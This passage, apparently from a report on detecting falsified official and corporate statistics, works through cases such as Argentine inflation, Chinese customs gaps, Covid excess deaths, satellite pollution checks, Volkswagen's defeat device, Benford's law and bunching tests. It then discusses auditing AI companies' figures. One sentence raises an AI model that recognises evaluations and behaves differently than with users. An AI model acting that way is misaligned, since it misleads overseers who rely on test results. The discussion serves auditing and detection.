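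Online prices in Argentina rose by an average of 20.1 per cent a year, compared with 8.4 per cent in the official series. To check whether supermarkets' online prices overstate inflation in general, Cavallo made the same comparison for four other Latin American countries. In Chile, the rates were 3.0 per cent online and 3.2 per cent officially. In Venezuela, where inflation was even higher than in Argentina, they were 27.4 and 29.4 per cent. The online and official rates were also close in Brazil and Colombia.

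Cavallo then tested innocent explanations for the Argentine gap. Prices at a small online-only shop for richer customers also rose much faster than the official index, which suggests the supermarket wasn't unusual. Sampling goods under price controls wouldn't explain the official figure either. The supermarket labelled these goods on its site, and the 597 that were controlled at some point had about the same average inflation as everything else, because shops raised prices quickly when each control ended. The gap also remained when Cavallo compared the same types of goods. The cost of the 45 foods in the basket that Argentina uses to measure extreme poverty rose by 91 per cent online and 31 per cent officially. For higher online prices to explain the gap, the supermarket's online customers would have had to be paying over 60 per cent more than people in its shops by the end of the period.

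The official rate rose and fell with the online rate, at a bit over a third of its level. Cavallo infers that someone was scaling down the final index, which takes fewer accomplices than altering thousands of prices. This is only a guess from the shape of the series, and the insiders' accounts collected by Aragão and Linsi suggest that officials bend methods more often than they invent numbers. The official rate was far too low, however officials produced it.

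The error also affected other statistics. Using online food prices, Cavallo estimates that 6.7 per cent of the population lived in extreme poverty in early 2011, compared with the official 2.5 per cent. Adjusting GDP for online inflation lowers annual growth from 10 per cent to 0.5 per cent, though this estimate is rough because supermarket goods are only part of GDP.

### Goods that shrink on the way to China

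Importers pay tax on what they declare to customs, so they have a reason to declare less. Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, checked their declarations against the records of the place the goods came from. For 1,663 products in 1998, they compared the imports from Hong Kong that China recorded with the exports to China that Hong Kong recorded:

gap = log(recorded exports) − log(recorded imports)

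If importers under-declare, Hong Kong should record more exports to China than China records as imports from Hong Kong. But the average gap was negative: for a typical product, China recorded more than Hong Kong did. This happened because many goods only pass through Hong Kong on their way from Taiwan and elsewhere, and Chinese customs officers recorded some of these as Hong Kong goods. Anyone who looked only at the average would have wrongly concluded that importers were honest.

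Fisman and Wei instead tested whether the gap grows with the tax rate:

gap = constant + β × tax rate + noise

The confusion over origin changes the constant and adds noise, but it shouldn't affect β, because China charges the same tax wherever the goods come from. Fisman and Wei estimated β at about 2.9, so each additional percentage point of tax goes with a gap about 3 per cent larger.

In 1996, Chinese tax rates on similar kinds of furniture differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the gap in reported trade was 64 per cent higher for the most heavily taxed kinds than for the least taxed. After China made the rates uniform in 1997, this second difference fell to about 3 per cent. Honest recording errors are unlikely to explain a difference that nearly disappeared when the tax rates became equal.

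The gap for a product was larger when similar products had low taxes, which suggests that importers were declaring highly taxed products as similar ones with lower taxes. They also seem to have understated prices, but Fisman and Wei found no sign that importers hid goods altogether. For products that were fully exempt from tariffs, the tax rate made no difference to the gap.

Comparing the two countries' customs records is a good way to show that evasion exists but a poor way to identify who is responsible. The tax rate explains only a little of why the gap between the records varies across products, so a large gap for one product is weak evidence of evasion. The method also misses any fraud in which exporter and importer agree on a false invoice, because both customs offices then record the same false value.

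### Covid deaths and excess deaths

It is much easier to establish that someone has died than that they died of Covid. Karlinsky and Kobak (2021), in *Tracking excess mortality across countries during the COVID-19 pandemic*, therefore collected figures for deaths from all causes in 103 countries and territories, and estimated how many people would have died without the pandemic. For each country they fitted

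deaths = usual level for that week or month + trend × year + noise

to the years 2015 to 2019 and extended it to 2020. Excess mortality is the actual number of deaths minus this prediction. Dividing it by the official number of Covid deaths gives what they call the undercount ratio.

Russia had about 500,000 excess deaths by April 2021 and 110,000 official Covid deaths, a ratio of 4.5. The ratio was 51 in Nicaragua and 100 in Tajikistan, which had 9,000 excess deaths and about 90 reported Covid deaths.

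The choice of baseline affects the estimate of excess deaths, but not enough to explain gaps this large. Russian deaths had been falling before the pandemic, so the trend puts expected deaths about 7,000 a month below the average for 2015 to 2019. Using that average as the baseline would lower the estimate for the 14 months by roughly 100,000, leaving 400,000 excess deaths.

Excess mortality also includes deaths from causes other than Covid. Some people might have died because hospitals were overwhelmed, but when weekly deaths doubled in Belgium's first wave, the official Covid count accounted for nearly all of the increase. In the studies that Karlinsky and Kobak cite, changes in accidents, murders, suicides and overdoses together came to no more than about 1 per cent of normal annual deaths. Karlinsky and Kobak also subtracted deaths from the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan and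 from a European heatwave. Lockdowns lowered excess mortality by suppressing influenza, which is probably why France and Belgium, which counted Covid deaths carefully, had ratios of only 0.7 and 0.6. A country with a ratio of 1 may therefore have slightly undercounted its Covid deaths.

Until June 2021, Peru appeared to be seriously under-reporting Covid deaths, because its excess deaths were 2.7 times its official Covid toll. It then reclassified earlier deaths under a broader definition of a Covid death, and the ratio fell to 1.0. Some countries counted only deaths confirmed by a laboratory test, while others included suspected cases. A country with few tests and a strict definition could therefore miss most of its Covid deaths without any official lying.

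Karlinsky and Kobak argue that very high ratios of excess deaths to reported Covid-19 deaths strongly suggest deliberate misdiagnosis or under-reporting. This is convincing for Tajikistan. Egypt's ratio was 13, which might reflect limited testing, so accusing it of the same would require knowing how many people it was testing.

The state usually keeps the register of deaths too, so the register isn't strictly an independent check. It still works because different officials run it and families need death certificates for burials and inheritance. But a government can refuse to publish the totals. China told Karlinsky and Kobak that it didn't have the data. Their figures for Belarus ended in June 2020, and those for Nicaragua in August 2020.

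### Sulphur dioxide above power stations

In July 2014 China tightened its limits on sulphur dioxide from existing coal-fired power stations. The maximum concentration allowed in a plant's chimney gas fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most places, and to 50 in "key regions", which are crowded and badly polluted. The plants report readings from automatic monitors in their chimneys, and a NASA satellite instrument measures the sulphur dioxide in the air above them.

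The monitors record a concentration inside a chimney, while the satellite records all the gas over a district, whoever emitted it. There is no simple way to convert one measurement into the other, so *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared percentage changes after the deadline. The study averaged the satellite readings within 35 kilometres of each plant, and kept only the 35 plants that had at least half of the power-generating capacity within that radius. It also allowed for the season, the weather and differences between years at each plant.

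| | Change in plants' own readings | Change in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|
| Key regions (limit of 50) | −40% | None |
| Other regions (limit of 200) | −28% | −19% |

In the other regions, the satellite readings fell less than the plants' own, as expected when the circle around a plant contains other sources of pollution. When Karplus and colleagues kept only plants with at least 70 per cent of the local capacity, the two falls were almost equal. But in the key regions, where the plants reported the biggest improvement, the satellite readings showed no improvement.

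Nearby factories could have cancelled out a real improvement by polluting more. Their monitors show no such increase, but the factories report those readings themselves, which weakens the evidence. Winter heating doesn't explain the result either, because the result holds when the winter months are left out. In the key regions, plants that stopped reporting for a few weeks, citing faulty pollution controls, often resumed with much better readings, which didn't happen at plants elsewhere.

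Still, Karplus and colleagues call manipulation only plausible. Plants might have shifted production to boilers without monitors, in which case accurate readings would overstate the overall improvement. The sample is also small, with at most about a dozen plants in the key regions. If the satellite had picked up the same share of the reported improvement in those regions as elsewhere, its readings would have fallen by about 28 per cent. If the two estimates are independent, the shortfall is slightly less than two standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

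### Methane inventories and satellites

Countries report their methane emissions to the United Nations under its climate convention, but they mostly calculate emissions instead of measuring them. A typical calculation multiplies the amount of an activity, such as oil production, by a generic figure for the methane released per unit. If that figure is wrong, even an honest report can be very inaccurate.

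Satellites measure how much methane is in the air, and researchers have to work out where it came from. Salata Institute's *Worldwide inference of national methane emissions by inversion of satellite observations* (2025) summarises a study by James East and colleagues that did this for 161 countries in 2023. They began with a map of reported emissions and used a model of the atmosphere to simulate the methane that a satellite ought to see. They then adjusted the map to make a sum of two penalties as small as possible. In simplified form, it is

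(mismatch with satellite data ÷ expected error)² + (change from reported emissions ÷ expected error)²

Because of the second penalty, the estimate depends partly on the report it is supposed to check. Where the satellite gets few clear views, the estimate stays close to what the government reported. The satellite made too few observations of Indonesia to correct the country's low figure for methane from coal mines, so agreement between the estimate and Indonesia's report is not evidence that the report is right.

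East and colleagues estimated global emissions from human activity at 375 million tonnes, 15 per cent above the 326 million tonnes in countries' reports. Different versions of their model gave totals from 299 to 392 million tonnes, a range that includes the official figure. Hydroelectric reservoirs, which countries generally leave out of their reports, contributed 24 million tonnes, so this omission could account for about half of the gap.

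In 44 countries, the satellite-based estimate of emissions was more than 50 per cent above the reported figure, but in another quarter of countries it was at least 23 per cent below. China reported 21.2 million tonnes from coal mines, while the satellite data implied 14.0 million. A government trying to look clean is unlikely to overstate its emissions by half. The pattern suggests poor generic figures more than manipulation, though it doesn't rule out manipulation by any particular country.

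An outside inventory can be wrong too. Satellite studies of the 2010s put China's human-caused methane 7 to 12 million tonnes a year below an older version of EDGAR, a widely used research database. EDGAR's compilers have since improved their methods for fossil fuels, rice and wastewater, and the latest version is lower by an average of 15.9 million tonnes a year. *Satellite-based emissions estimate indicates progress toward China's methane mitigation goals* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still finds 13 per cent less human-caused methane in eastern and central China than the inventories do. But its total for the region, which includes natural sources, is 53 million tonnes a year, while two other models of the atmosphere give about 48 million and 58 to 68 million. With disagreements that large, satellites can't show whether a country has under-reported its emissions by a tenth.

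Even so, they can raise useful questions about a company. China National Petroleum Corporation, the country's largest oil and gas producer, reported that its methane emissions per unit of output fell by 44 per cent between 2019 and 2024. Huang and colleagues estimate that the same measure for the whole Chinese oil and gas sector fell by 1.7 per cent a year, or about 8 per cent over the period. The two figures match only in direction, though Huang and colleagues describe them as consistent. It would be worth asking whether the company improved much faster than its rivals or defines its emissions more narrowly.

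Researchers can also use satellites to check whether a pledge made any difference. The University of Michigan's *Global urban methane emissions are growing more than estimated* uses satellite measurements to show that urban methane emissions have risen by 6 per cent since 2019, growth that inventories missed. Emissions grew about as fast in cities that had joined the C40 network's climate pledges as in cities that had not.

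### What makes a good independent signal

The successful checks use physical or commercial evidence that is hard to fake, usually recorded by someone whose interests differ from the reporter's. The analyst also needs a baseline of reporters who are honest, or at least have less reason to cheat.

| Reported figure | Trace | Keeper of the record | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentine inflation | Prices on sale | Supermarkets | Four other countries |
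| Imports into China | Goods leaving Hong Kong | Hong Kong customs | Products with low or no tax |
| Covid deaths | Deaths from all causes | Death registries | Countries that counted carefully |
| Sulphur dioxide | Gas in the air | NASA | Plants with a looser limit |
| Methane | Gas in the air | Space agencies and other satellite operators | No reliable group |

An outside measurement is hard to fake when the easiest way to change it is to make the report true. A supermarket that advertised false low prices would have to sell at those prices. A power station can lower a satellite's reading of its pollution by burning less coal or cleaning its smoke, both of which reduce its actual emissions.

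An outside record can be a useful check even if its keeper isn't neutral. Supermarkets want to make money, but they gain nothing by making Argentine inflation look high. Death registries are the weakest in this respect, since they answer to the same government as the health ministry. The check on methane is becoming stronger. IEA's *Methane data and transparency continue to improve* counts more than 25 satellites in orbit that can provide useful data, so if a country disputes one instrument's reading, its emissions can be checked with another.

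Methane is the only case without a baseline for the gap to expect between an honest country's reports and outside measurements. Because so many countries use generic figures in their methane reports, no group of reports is accurate enough to provide one.

### Volkswagen and tests that the tested party can recognise

A check can have all these features and still fail if the party being checked knows when the check is happening. Before selling a car in the United States, a manufacturer has to show that the car's exhaust meets the legal limits. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the laboratory test, in which a car is driven on rollers following a fixed schedule of speeds.

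In 2014 a West Virginia University team working for the International Council on Clean Transportation published measurements of nitrogen oxide emissions from three diesel cars, taken on ordinary roads with portable instruments in the cars. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit per mile, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit.

The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit when tested with the same kind of equipment. This suggests that the Volkswagens' high road readings weren't due only to inaccurate portable instruments, or to hills and hard acceleration, which raise any car's emissions. Both Volkswagens passed when the team tested them on rollers at a Californian regulator's laboratory, so they weren't simply broken.

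Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update. The regulator, the California Air Resources Board, then modified the official test by repeating one part of it many times, and emissions climbed as the test went on. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software recognised official tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel and how long the engine had been running, and fully switched on the pollution controls only during those tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

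The laboratory's readings were accurate, and Volkswagen didn't control the instruments. It controlled how the car behaved during the test, so the car's true emissions in the laboratory differed from its true emissions on the road, and the laboratory measured the wrong ones. A second laboratory following the same schedule would have got the same result, so repeating the test would only have made people more confident in a false figure.

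Testers can measure ordinary use, as the satellites do above power stations, or change details of the test that shouldn't affect the result. Neither method has to be very precise when the difference is a factor of 15. An AI model that can tell an evaluation from ordinary use poses the same problem, though its developer may not have intended it to behave differently. An outsider could then reproduce the company's published scores exactly and still not know how the model behaves with users.

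## Testing the digits of reported numbers

Analysts often have no second measurement from a supermarket, satellite or foreign customs office to compare with the reported numbers. They can still check how often each digit appears in those numbers, because people who invent numbers tend to choose digits in different proportions from those in real invoice amounts or population counts.

### Benford's law

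The astronomer Simon Newcomb discovered the prevalence of low first digits in 1881, and Frank Benford, a physicist at General Electric, rediscovered it in 1938. Under Benford's law, the share of numbers whose first digit is *d* is

P(*d*) = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share (%) | 30.1 | 17.6 | 12.5 | 9.7 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 4.6 |

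Harford (2011), in *Look out for No. 1*, explains the pattern by percentage growth. An economy worth 1 billion has to double before its size begins with a 2, but one worth 9 billion needs to grow by only 11 per cent to reach 10 billion. An economy growing at a steady rate therefore spends much longer with 1 as its first digit than with 9.

The formula follows from putting the numbers on a logarithmic scale, where the distances from 1 to 10 and from 10 to 100 are each one unit. Within each unit, numbers beginning with *d* occupy a stretch of length log₁₀(*d* + 1) − log₁₀(*d*), which equals log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*). The law therefore holds if the numbers spread evenly over whole units of this scale. Repeated multiplication and mixing numbers from many different sources both tend to produce such a spread. A company's ledger combines both, because each entry is a price times a quantity and the entries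 cover everything from pencils to buildings.

Numbers in a narrow range don't follow Benford's law. For example, almost all adults' heights in centimetres begin with a 1. Assigned numbers, such as telephone numbers and postcodes, and numbers with a low maximum, such as percentages, don't follow it either.

Converting every figure from dollars to yen leaves the share of each digit unchanged, because it only shifts the numbers along the logarithmic scale. An official who adds 10 per cent to every figure also leaves these shares unchanged, so the test can't detect exaggeration by a constant factor, however large.

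The economist Hal Varian suggested in 1972 that departures from Benford's law might reveal fraud in data submitted to support planning decisions. American courts at every level have since admitted such evidence in criminal cases, according to *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (2026).

### How large a misfit matters

The usual test adds up the misfit over the nine digits, where *n* is how many numbers the sample contains:

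χ² = *n* × sum of [(observed share − expected share)² ÷ expected share]

This is the chi-square statistic. When the law holds and the numbers are independent of one another, it averages 8 and exceeds 15.5 in only 5 per cent of samples, so analysts usually treat anything above 15.5 as suspicious.

Because the formula multiplies by *n*, a slight misfit becomes significant in a large enough sample. Suppose 31.1 per cent of numbers begin with a 1 instead of 30.1 per cent, and the other digits are rarer in proportion. χ² is about 0.5 with 1,000 numbers, but about 47 with 100,000, which is enough to fail the test. Real data rarely follow the law exactly, so honest data will nearly always fail if there are enough of them. Kossovsky (2021) argues that analysts are wrong to use the test on almost any real data. *Severe Testing of Benford's Law* (Cerqueti and Lupi, 2022) re-examines six of his examples,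 including the populations of 19,509 American towns and the distances to 48,111 stars. All six fail the chi-square test, although nobody suspects that the star distances were fabricated.

Small samples have the opposite problem. Cano-Rodríguez (2025), in *How Much Is Too Much?*, calculated how many numbers a cheat would have to replace before the expected χ² reached the 5 per cent threshold, assuming that the replacements begin with each digit equally often:

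| Numbers in the sample | Share the cheat would have to replace |
|---|---|
| 100 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 4.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.43% |

Many auditors prefer the mean absolute deviation, which is the average size of the gap between the observed and expected shares of the nine digits. The accounting researcher Mark Nigrini proposed the customary cut-offs. A deviation below 0.006 is "close conformity", 0.006 to 0.012 is "acceptable", 0.012 to 0.015 is "marginally acceptable", and anything higher is "nonconformity". He recommended the measure because its formula does not include the sample size.

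Cerqueti and Lupi show that the same cutoffs don't suit data sets of every size. For numbers that follow Benford's law perfectly, their formula gives an average deviation of about 0.235 ÷ √*n*, where *n* is the number of figures tested. That is 0.0235 for 100 numbers, well inside the "nonconformity" band, but only 0.0023 for 10,000. In a very large data set, a cheat could replace nearly a fifth of the numbers and still be in the "acceptable" band.

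The cut-offs come from experience with many data sets, not from a calculation of how often honest data would exceed them. They have also changed over time. Iudica (2012), a student thesis on the law's uses in accounting, reproduces a 2000 version in which nonconformity began at 0.012. Cerqueti and Lupi propose that the analyst decide how large a misfit would matter in practice, then test whether the data provide good evidence of a misfit at least that large. This is easier to defend, though the analyst still has to choose the size.

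Passing a digit test is weaker evidence that figures are genuine when the sample is small. A study by Amiram, Bozanic and Rouen found that 86 per cent of American companies' annual accounts passed a related test, and concluded that most accounts conform to Benford's law. But the average set of accounts had only 125 figures. Cano-Rodríguez calculates that a company could have replaced about a third of them and still expected to pass.

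### Last digits

Later digits in a number are more evenly distributed. Under Benford's law, the second digit is 0 in 12 per cent of cases and 9 in 8.5 per cent, and by the fourth place each digit appears in very close to 10 per cent of cases. The last digit of a long number should therefore be equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. This is often true even of numbers whose range is too narrow for the first-digit test, such as factory outputs all between 20,000 and 30,000 tonnes.

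People who try to invent random digits usually favour certain digits and avoid pairs such as 11 and 77. Iudica describes an American bar owner who made up his receipts at the end of each working day. The tax authorities noticed that too many of the figures ended in 40 and 60.

Rounding is the main innocent explanation for unusual patterns in last digits. Someone who doesn't know their exact age may give the census a round number, and a shop may price everything in tens. Analysts therefore often leave out numbers ending in 0 or 5, or compare each reporter with others who have the same reasons to round.

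### A World Bank project in Kenya

The most detailed example of digit tests working comes from an aid project in drought-prone parts of Kenya. In *Detecting Corruption*, Ensminger and Leder-Luis examined the reports of 11 districts from 2003 to 2009. The reports listed 4,339 items of spending, such as a classroom or a repaired well, and the number of men and women who took part in each activity. Running ten tests on each district raised the chance of a false alarm, so they counted a result only if honest data would produce it less than 0.5 per cent of the time.

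One test pooled all digits after the first, except 0s and 5s, and compared how often each appeared with the share expected for its position. The spending figures alone provided 9,371 digits. They had too many 2s and 8s and too few 1s and 9s, and the participant counts showed the same pattern. African censuses have a similar excess of ages ending in 2 and 8, because many older people estimate their age.

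Careless bookkeeping could also produce odd digits, so Ensminger and Leder-Luis devised a test for errors that would profit an embezzler. An embezzler should put high digits where they add the most money. In 2007, an extra 10,000 shillings was worth about $150, while an extra shilling was worth almost nothing. The average digit in the ten-thousands place was higher than in any of 100,000 simulated sets of honest data. The excess was especially large in 2007, when Kenya held a presidential election and, according to people the researchers interviewed, politicians diverted project money into the campaign.

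Other tests looked for rounding, missing digit pairs and repeated amounts. Officials in Tana River district claimed to have run eight training courses in different villages during the same three weeks, more than they had vehicles or staff for. They reported a cost of exactly 245,392 shillings for each of three courses, although food was charged per head and the number of trainees ranged from 51 to 172 across the eight.

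The standard first-digit test would have missed all of this if the researchers had run it only on the combined data. The 11 districts passed as a group, but seven failed individually. Officials in different districts seem to have favoured different digits, and their preferences cancelled out in the combined data. In Ijara district, amounts began with a 2 almost twice as often as expected.

The World Bank's own investigators had separately spent two years auditing the project. They checked 28,000 transactions against receipts, bank statements and vehicle logs, interviewed suppliers, and judged 66 per cent to be suspected frauds or questionable. Five of the districts they audited were also in the digit study:

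| District | Digit tests failed (of 10) | Transactions the auditors found suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Wajir | 7 | 75% |
| Isiolo | 6 | 74% |
| Samburu | 6 | 68% |
| Garissa | 6 | 62% |
| Tana River | 3 | 44% |

The correlation is 0.93, but with only five districts its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.26 to nearly 1. Without one district, Tana River, the correlation in the table falls to about 0.6, and four points are too few to establish much. Even in the best district, the audit found 44 per cent of transactions suspect, so the comparison can't show how many tests an honest district would fail.

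Ensminger and Leder-Luis also applied their test of later digits to a World Bank survey in which businesses in 154 countries report their sales and number of employees. The digits fit the expected pattern less well in countries with weaker control of corruption. This makes it less likely that the Kenyan result was a fluke, though businesses in those countries may also keep worse records.

### Greek public finances

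The best-known use of Benford's law on government figures is *Fact and Fiction in EU-Governmental Economic Data* (2011), by Bernhard Rauch and three colleagues. They tested the first digits of the GDP, public debt and deficit figures that member states had sent to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Each country supplied up to 156 figures a year from 1999 to 2009. Of the 16 countries then using the euro, Greece's figures deviated most from Benford's law on average.

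It is tempting to conclude that the test could have exposed Greece's false accounts before the country adopted the euro in 2001. The full results, which Iudica reproduces, are less impressive:

| Country | Average χ², 1999–2009 | χ² in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | 17.7 | 26.3 |
| Belgium | 17.2 | 14.1 |
| Austria | 15.3 | 32.0 |
| Germany | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| Italy | 12.4 | 13.6 |
| Portugal | 10.2 | 12.4 |
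| Netherlands | 7.8 | 6.1 |

Belgium's average was almost the same as Greece's, and its 39.3 in 2003 was the largest value for any euro country in any year. An investigator using the data for 2000 would have investigated Austria first.

The threshold of 15.5 is also doubtful here, because it assumes that the numbers are independent, but national accounts list totals alongside their components and include several measures close to GDP. In 2008, 34 per cent of the Greek figures began with a 2, nearly twice the expected share. Greek GDP and public debt were both between €200 billion and €300 billion that year, so even honest accounts would have contained quite a few figures beginning with a 2. Overlaps like these probably help explain why 15 of the 16 countries had an average above 8.

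*Deficit versus social statistics* (Rauch, Göttsche and colleagues, 2014) compared each country's deficit data with its social security statistics, which governments have less reason to falsify. The deficit data fitted the expected digit pattern worse in 26 of 27 countries, and Rauch and colleagues conclude that governments widely misreport their deficits. Comparing two sets of figures from one country is a better design than ranking countries, but the two sets may differ in how widely their numbers spread or how much they overlap, and either difference could affect the fit.

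However, *Benford's Law and Macroeconomic Data Quality* (Gonzalez-Garcia and Pastor Campos, 2009), an IMF study, compared the results of digit tests with the IMF's own assessments of countries' statistics. It found that figures can fail the test because the economy changed abruptly, rather than because the data are poor. Greece's test result fits what investigators later established, but it would have been a poor reason to accuse the country in 2000.

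### Disputed elections

Honest vote counts can fail a test of first digits, even when thousands of polling stations report them, because authorities usually design voting districts to have similar numbers of voters. If 500 to 900 people vote in each district and a candidate wins 50 to 70 per cent of them, her totals will lie between 250 and 630, and none will begin with 1, 7, 8 or 9. After the American presidential election of 2020, people on social media presented this kind of pattern in Joe Biden's local totals as proof of fraud. The political scientist Walter Mebane, who had pioneered digit tests for elections, publicly called such uses of Benford's law inappropriate.

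Mebane's own method uses the second digit, which is less sensitive to the size of districts, but it is also controversial. In 2011 Deckert, Myagkov and Ordeshook tried digit tests on simulated elections and on real ones that other evidence suggested were clean or fraudulent, and found them about as accurate as tossing a coin. Mebane replied that the simulations didn't resemble any actual election, and that an analyst has to allow for ordinary behaviour such as tactical voting, which also shifts the digits. But he accepted that it was an open question whether the tests could detect fraud. Until someone answers that question, an odd pattern of digits can justify recounting some ballots but not overturning a result.

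### Fabricators who know the law

A cheat who has heard of Benford's law can try to make up numbers that follow it. Harford notes that the monthly returns of Bernard Madoff, who ran an enormous investment fraud, were consistent with the law.

Barabesi, Cerioli and colleagues (2025), in *Robust inference under Benford's law*, use digit tests to try to catch traders who fake customs declarations. They assume that a cheat picks first digits in the right proportions but takes less care with the rest, so their tests concentrate on what remains of a number after its first digit. For a declaration of €4,720, they move the decimal point to get 4.72 and use the 0.72. Under Benford's law, small remainders are slightly more common than large ones, in proportions the researchers can calculate.

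They tried the method on two traders whom investigators in an EU country already suspected. Both passed the ordinary first-digit test, with p-values of about 0.6, meaning honest data would often fit worse. On the later digits, at least one of the new tests gave a p-value below 0.0001 for the first trader and about 0.002 for the second.

The second trader's close fit to Benford's law was also strange, because customs declarations tend to follow the law only if a trader deals in enough different products. As a rule of thumb, a trader should have at least one kind of product for every five transactions, and this one had about one for every twenty. Barabesi and colleagues do not call either trader a fraud, because unusual but legal business might explain the digits.

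A cheat could also defeat these tests by having a computer draw every digit from the right distribution. Ensminger and Leder-Luis argue that this is harder than it sounds, because the false figures have to match receipts, bank statements and vehicle logs, and everyone involved has a reason to steal a little extra. Their argument is good for a project spread over 11 districts, but much weaker for a company where a few people prepare the published figures and no outsider sees the receipts.

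### What AI companies' figures allow

AI companies publish too few suitable numbers for a first-digit test. Among 50 numbers that follow Benford's law, only about 2.3 should begin with a 9. A common rule for the chi-square test requires at least five expected cases in every category, which here means about 110 numbers. The test would also be very weak, because Cano-Rodríguez's figures imply that a company reporting 50 numbers could invent half of them and still expect to pass.

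A long system card may contain several hundred numbers, but most are percentages. Suppose a company publishes 50 benchmark scores, half in the eighties and half in the nineties. All of them begin with an 8 or a 9, whereas under Benford's law fewer than 10 per cent would. χ² is about 467, so the scores would fail the test by a wide margin even if every one were correct.

Testing last digits is no better. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, each task is worth 0.2 percentage points, so every honest score from a single run ends in an even digit when the company reports one decimal place. An analyst who didn't know this might think the lack of odd digits meant the scores were invented. But an analyst who knows the number of tasks can check whether a score is possible. A single run of 500 tasks can't produce a score of 83.3 per cent, so a company that reports one must have averaged several runs, given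 partial credit, left out some tasks or made a mistake.

The other published figures are even less suitable for digit tests. A company trains only a few large models a year, and the European Commission asks for their training compute to two significant figures, which removes the later digits. Counts of serious incidents are likely to be small.

Companies do keep internal records that are large and varied enough for digit tests. A computing cluster's job log records how many chips each job used and for how long. A ten-minute test on one chip uses about 0.17 chip-hours, while a three-month training run on 50,000 chips uses more than 100 million. Ledgers of itemised expenses also contain many thousands of entries that vary widely in size. Outsiders rarely see either kind of record. Ensminger and Leder-Luis had difficulty getting data even from the World Bank, a public institution that had promised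 to publish it. One of them negotiated with the bank for two years, and it released only about two-thirds of the reports.

Honest job logs can contain many repeated values, because engineers often run the same job thousands of times with the same settings, and a cluster may stop every job after 24 hours. An auditor would therefore be safer comparing one cluster or month with another, as the Kenyan study did with districts, than expecting a close fit to Benford's law.

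Even then, the test would work poorly for checking training compute, because a handful of very large jobs account for most of the total. A company could bring its total below a legal threshold by deleting five entries from a log of 100,000, which would hardly change the distribution of digits. The test is more promising for expense ledgers, since people enter many of the amounts by hand and a fraud large enough to matter might need hundreds of false entries. An auditor could use unusual digit patterns in a ledger to choose which invoices to check.

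## Looking for figures heaped at a threshold or suspiciously smooth

When a reward or legal duty depends on a threshold, manipulated figures should pile up just on the favourable side of it, a pattern economists call bunching. This prediction is sharper than those of digit tests, which ignore the reporter's incentives. Analysts can also check daily or quarterly figures for suspicious smoothness, because people who invent or tidy up a series often give it less random variation than real events have.

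### Measuring a jump

Suppose factories have to keep a pollutant below 100 units. An inspector collects 243 reports between 85 and 115 and sorts them into bands:

| Reported value | 85–90 | 90–95 | 95–100 | 100–105 | 105–110 | 110–115 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reports | 50 | 54 | 58 | 29 | 27 | 25 |

There are twice as many reports just below the limit as just above it. But honest counts can also rise or fall steadily across a limit, so comparing the two nearest bands can mislead. To account for this, McCrary (2007) in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design* fits a separate line to the counts on each side and extends both to the limit. Here the left-hand line reaches 60 and the right-hand line reaches 30. The jump is the difference in logarithms, ln(30) − ln(60) = −0.69.

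The standard error of the jump is approximately

√[4.8 × (1/*A* + 1/*B*)]

where *A* and *B* are the heights of the two lines at the limit, each multiplied by the number of bands on that side. In the example they are 180 and 90, and the standard error is 0.28. The jump is about 2.5 standard errors from zero, and honest data would produce one this large, in either direction, about 1.4 per cent of the time. (In practice analysts use much narrower bands and give the ones nearest the limit the most weight.) The multiplier of 4.8 is the price of allowing for a slope, since it is hard to say exactly where a sloping line ends.

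McCrary applied the test to 16,917 elections to the US House of Representatives and found no jump at the point where the Democratic candidate wins, as one would expect if nobody can control a popular vote precisely. He did find a jump at 50 per cent in 35,052 votes taken by the House itself between 1857 and 2004. It measured 0.52, or 6.6 standard errors, and bills were 2.6 times as likely to pass by one or two votes as to fail by one or two.

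That result can occur even when every vote is counted correctly, because representatives can trade votes in advance and leaders have good reason to bring up bills they expect to pass narrowly. The jump is evidence that somebody could control the outcome precisely, but it doesn't show that anyone reported a false count.

The test also misses some manipulation. McCrary gives the example of teachers who push some pupils' marks above a pass mark and an equal number below it, which leaves no jump. There would also be no jump if every factory subtracted ten units from every reading.

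### Small profits

Companies dislike reporting a loss, even a tiny one. Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, examined the annual earnings of American companies from 1976 to 1994 and found fewer small losses and more small profits than a smooth distribution would contain. They estimated that 30 to 44 per cent of the companies that would have made a small loss managed to report a profit instead. The pattern was weaker around the previous year's earnings, where companies turned an estimated 8 to 12 per cent of small decreases into increases.

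The jump at zero could come from researchers' methods rather than manipulation. To compare large and small companies, researchers usually divide earnings by market value. Investors value loss-making companies differently, so the division itself might move small losses away from zero. Researchers may also lose some loss-making companies when they select their sample. Burgstahler and Chuk (2014) examined both effects and concluded that they don't explain the jump.

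It is less clear how the companies do it. Accountants have some freedom over when to record income and costs, but researchers who looked for unusual accounting adjustments among companies with small profits could not confirm that these were the main cause. In *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, Roychowdhury found signs that managers instead changed how they ran the business, by offering discounts to bring sales forward, cutting spending on things like research, and making more goods than they needed. Making extra goods spreads a factory's fixed costs over more units, so each unit sold appears to cost less. An auditor could confirm every transaction behind the resulting profit, but these choices may leave the company worse off.

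### Blue-sky days

Between 2001 and 2010, China judged city officials partly on how many "blue-sky days" their city had, meaning days when an air pollution index was 100 or lower. In the second half of the decade, a city with automatic monitors got full marks for air quality if more than 85 per cent of its days qualified. Cities reported the readings themselves.

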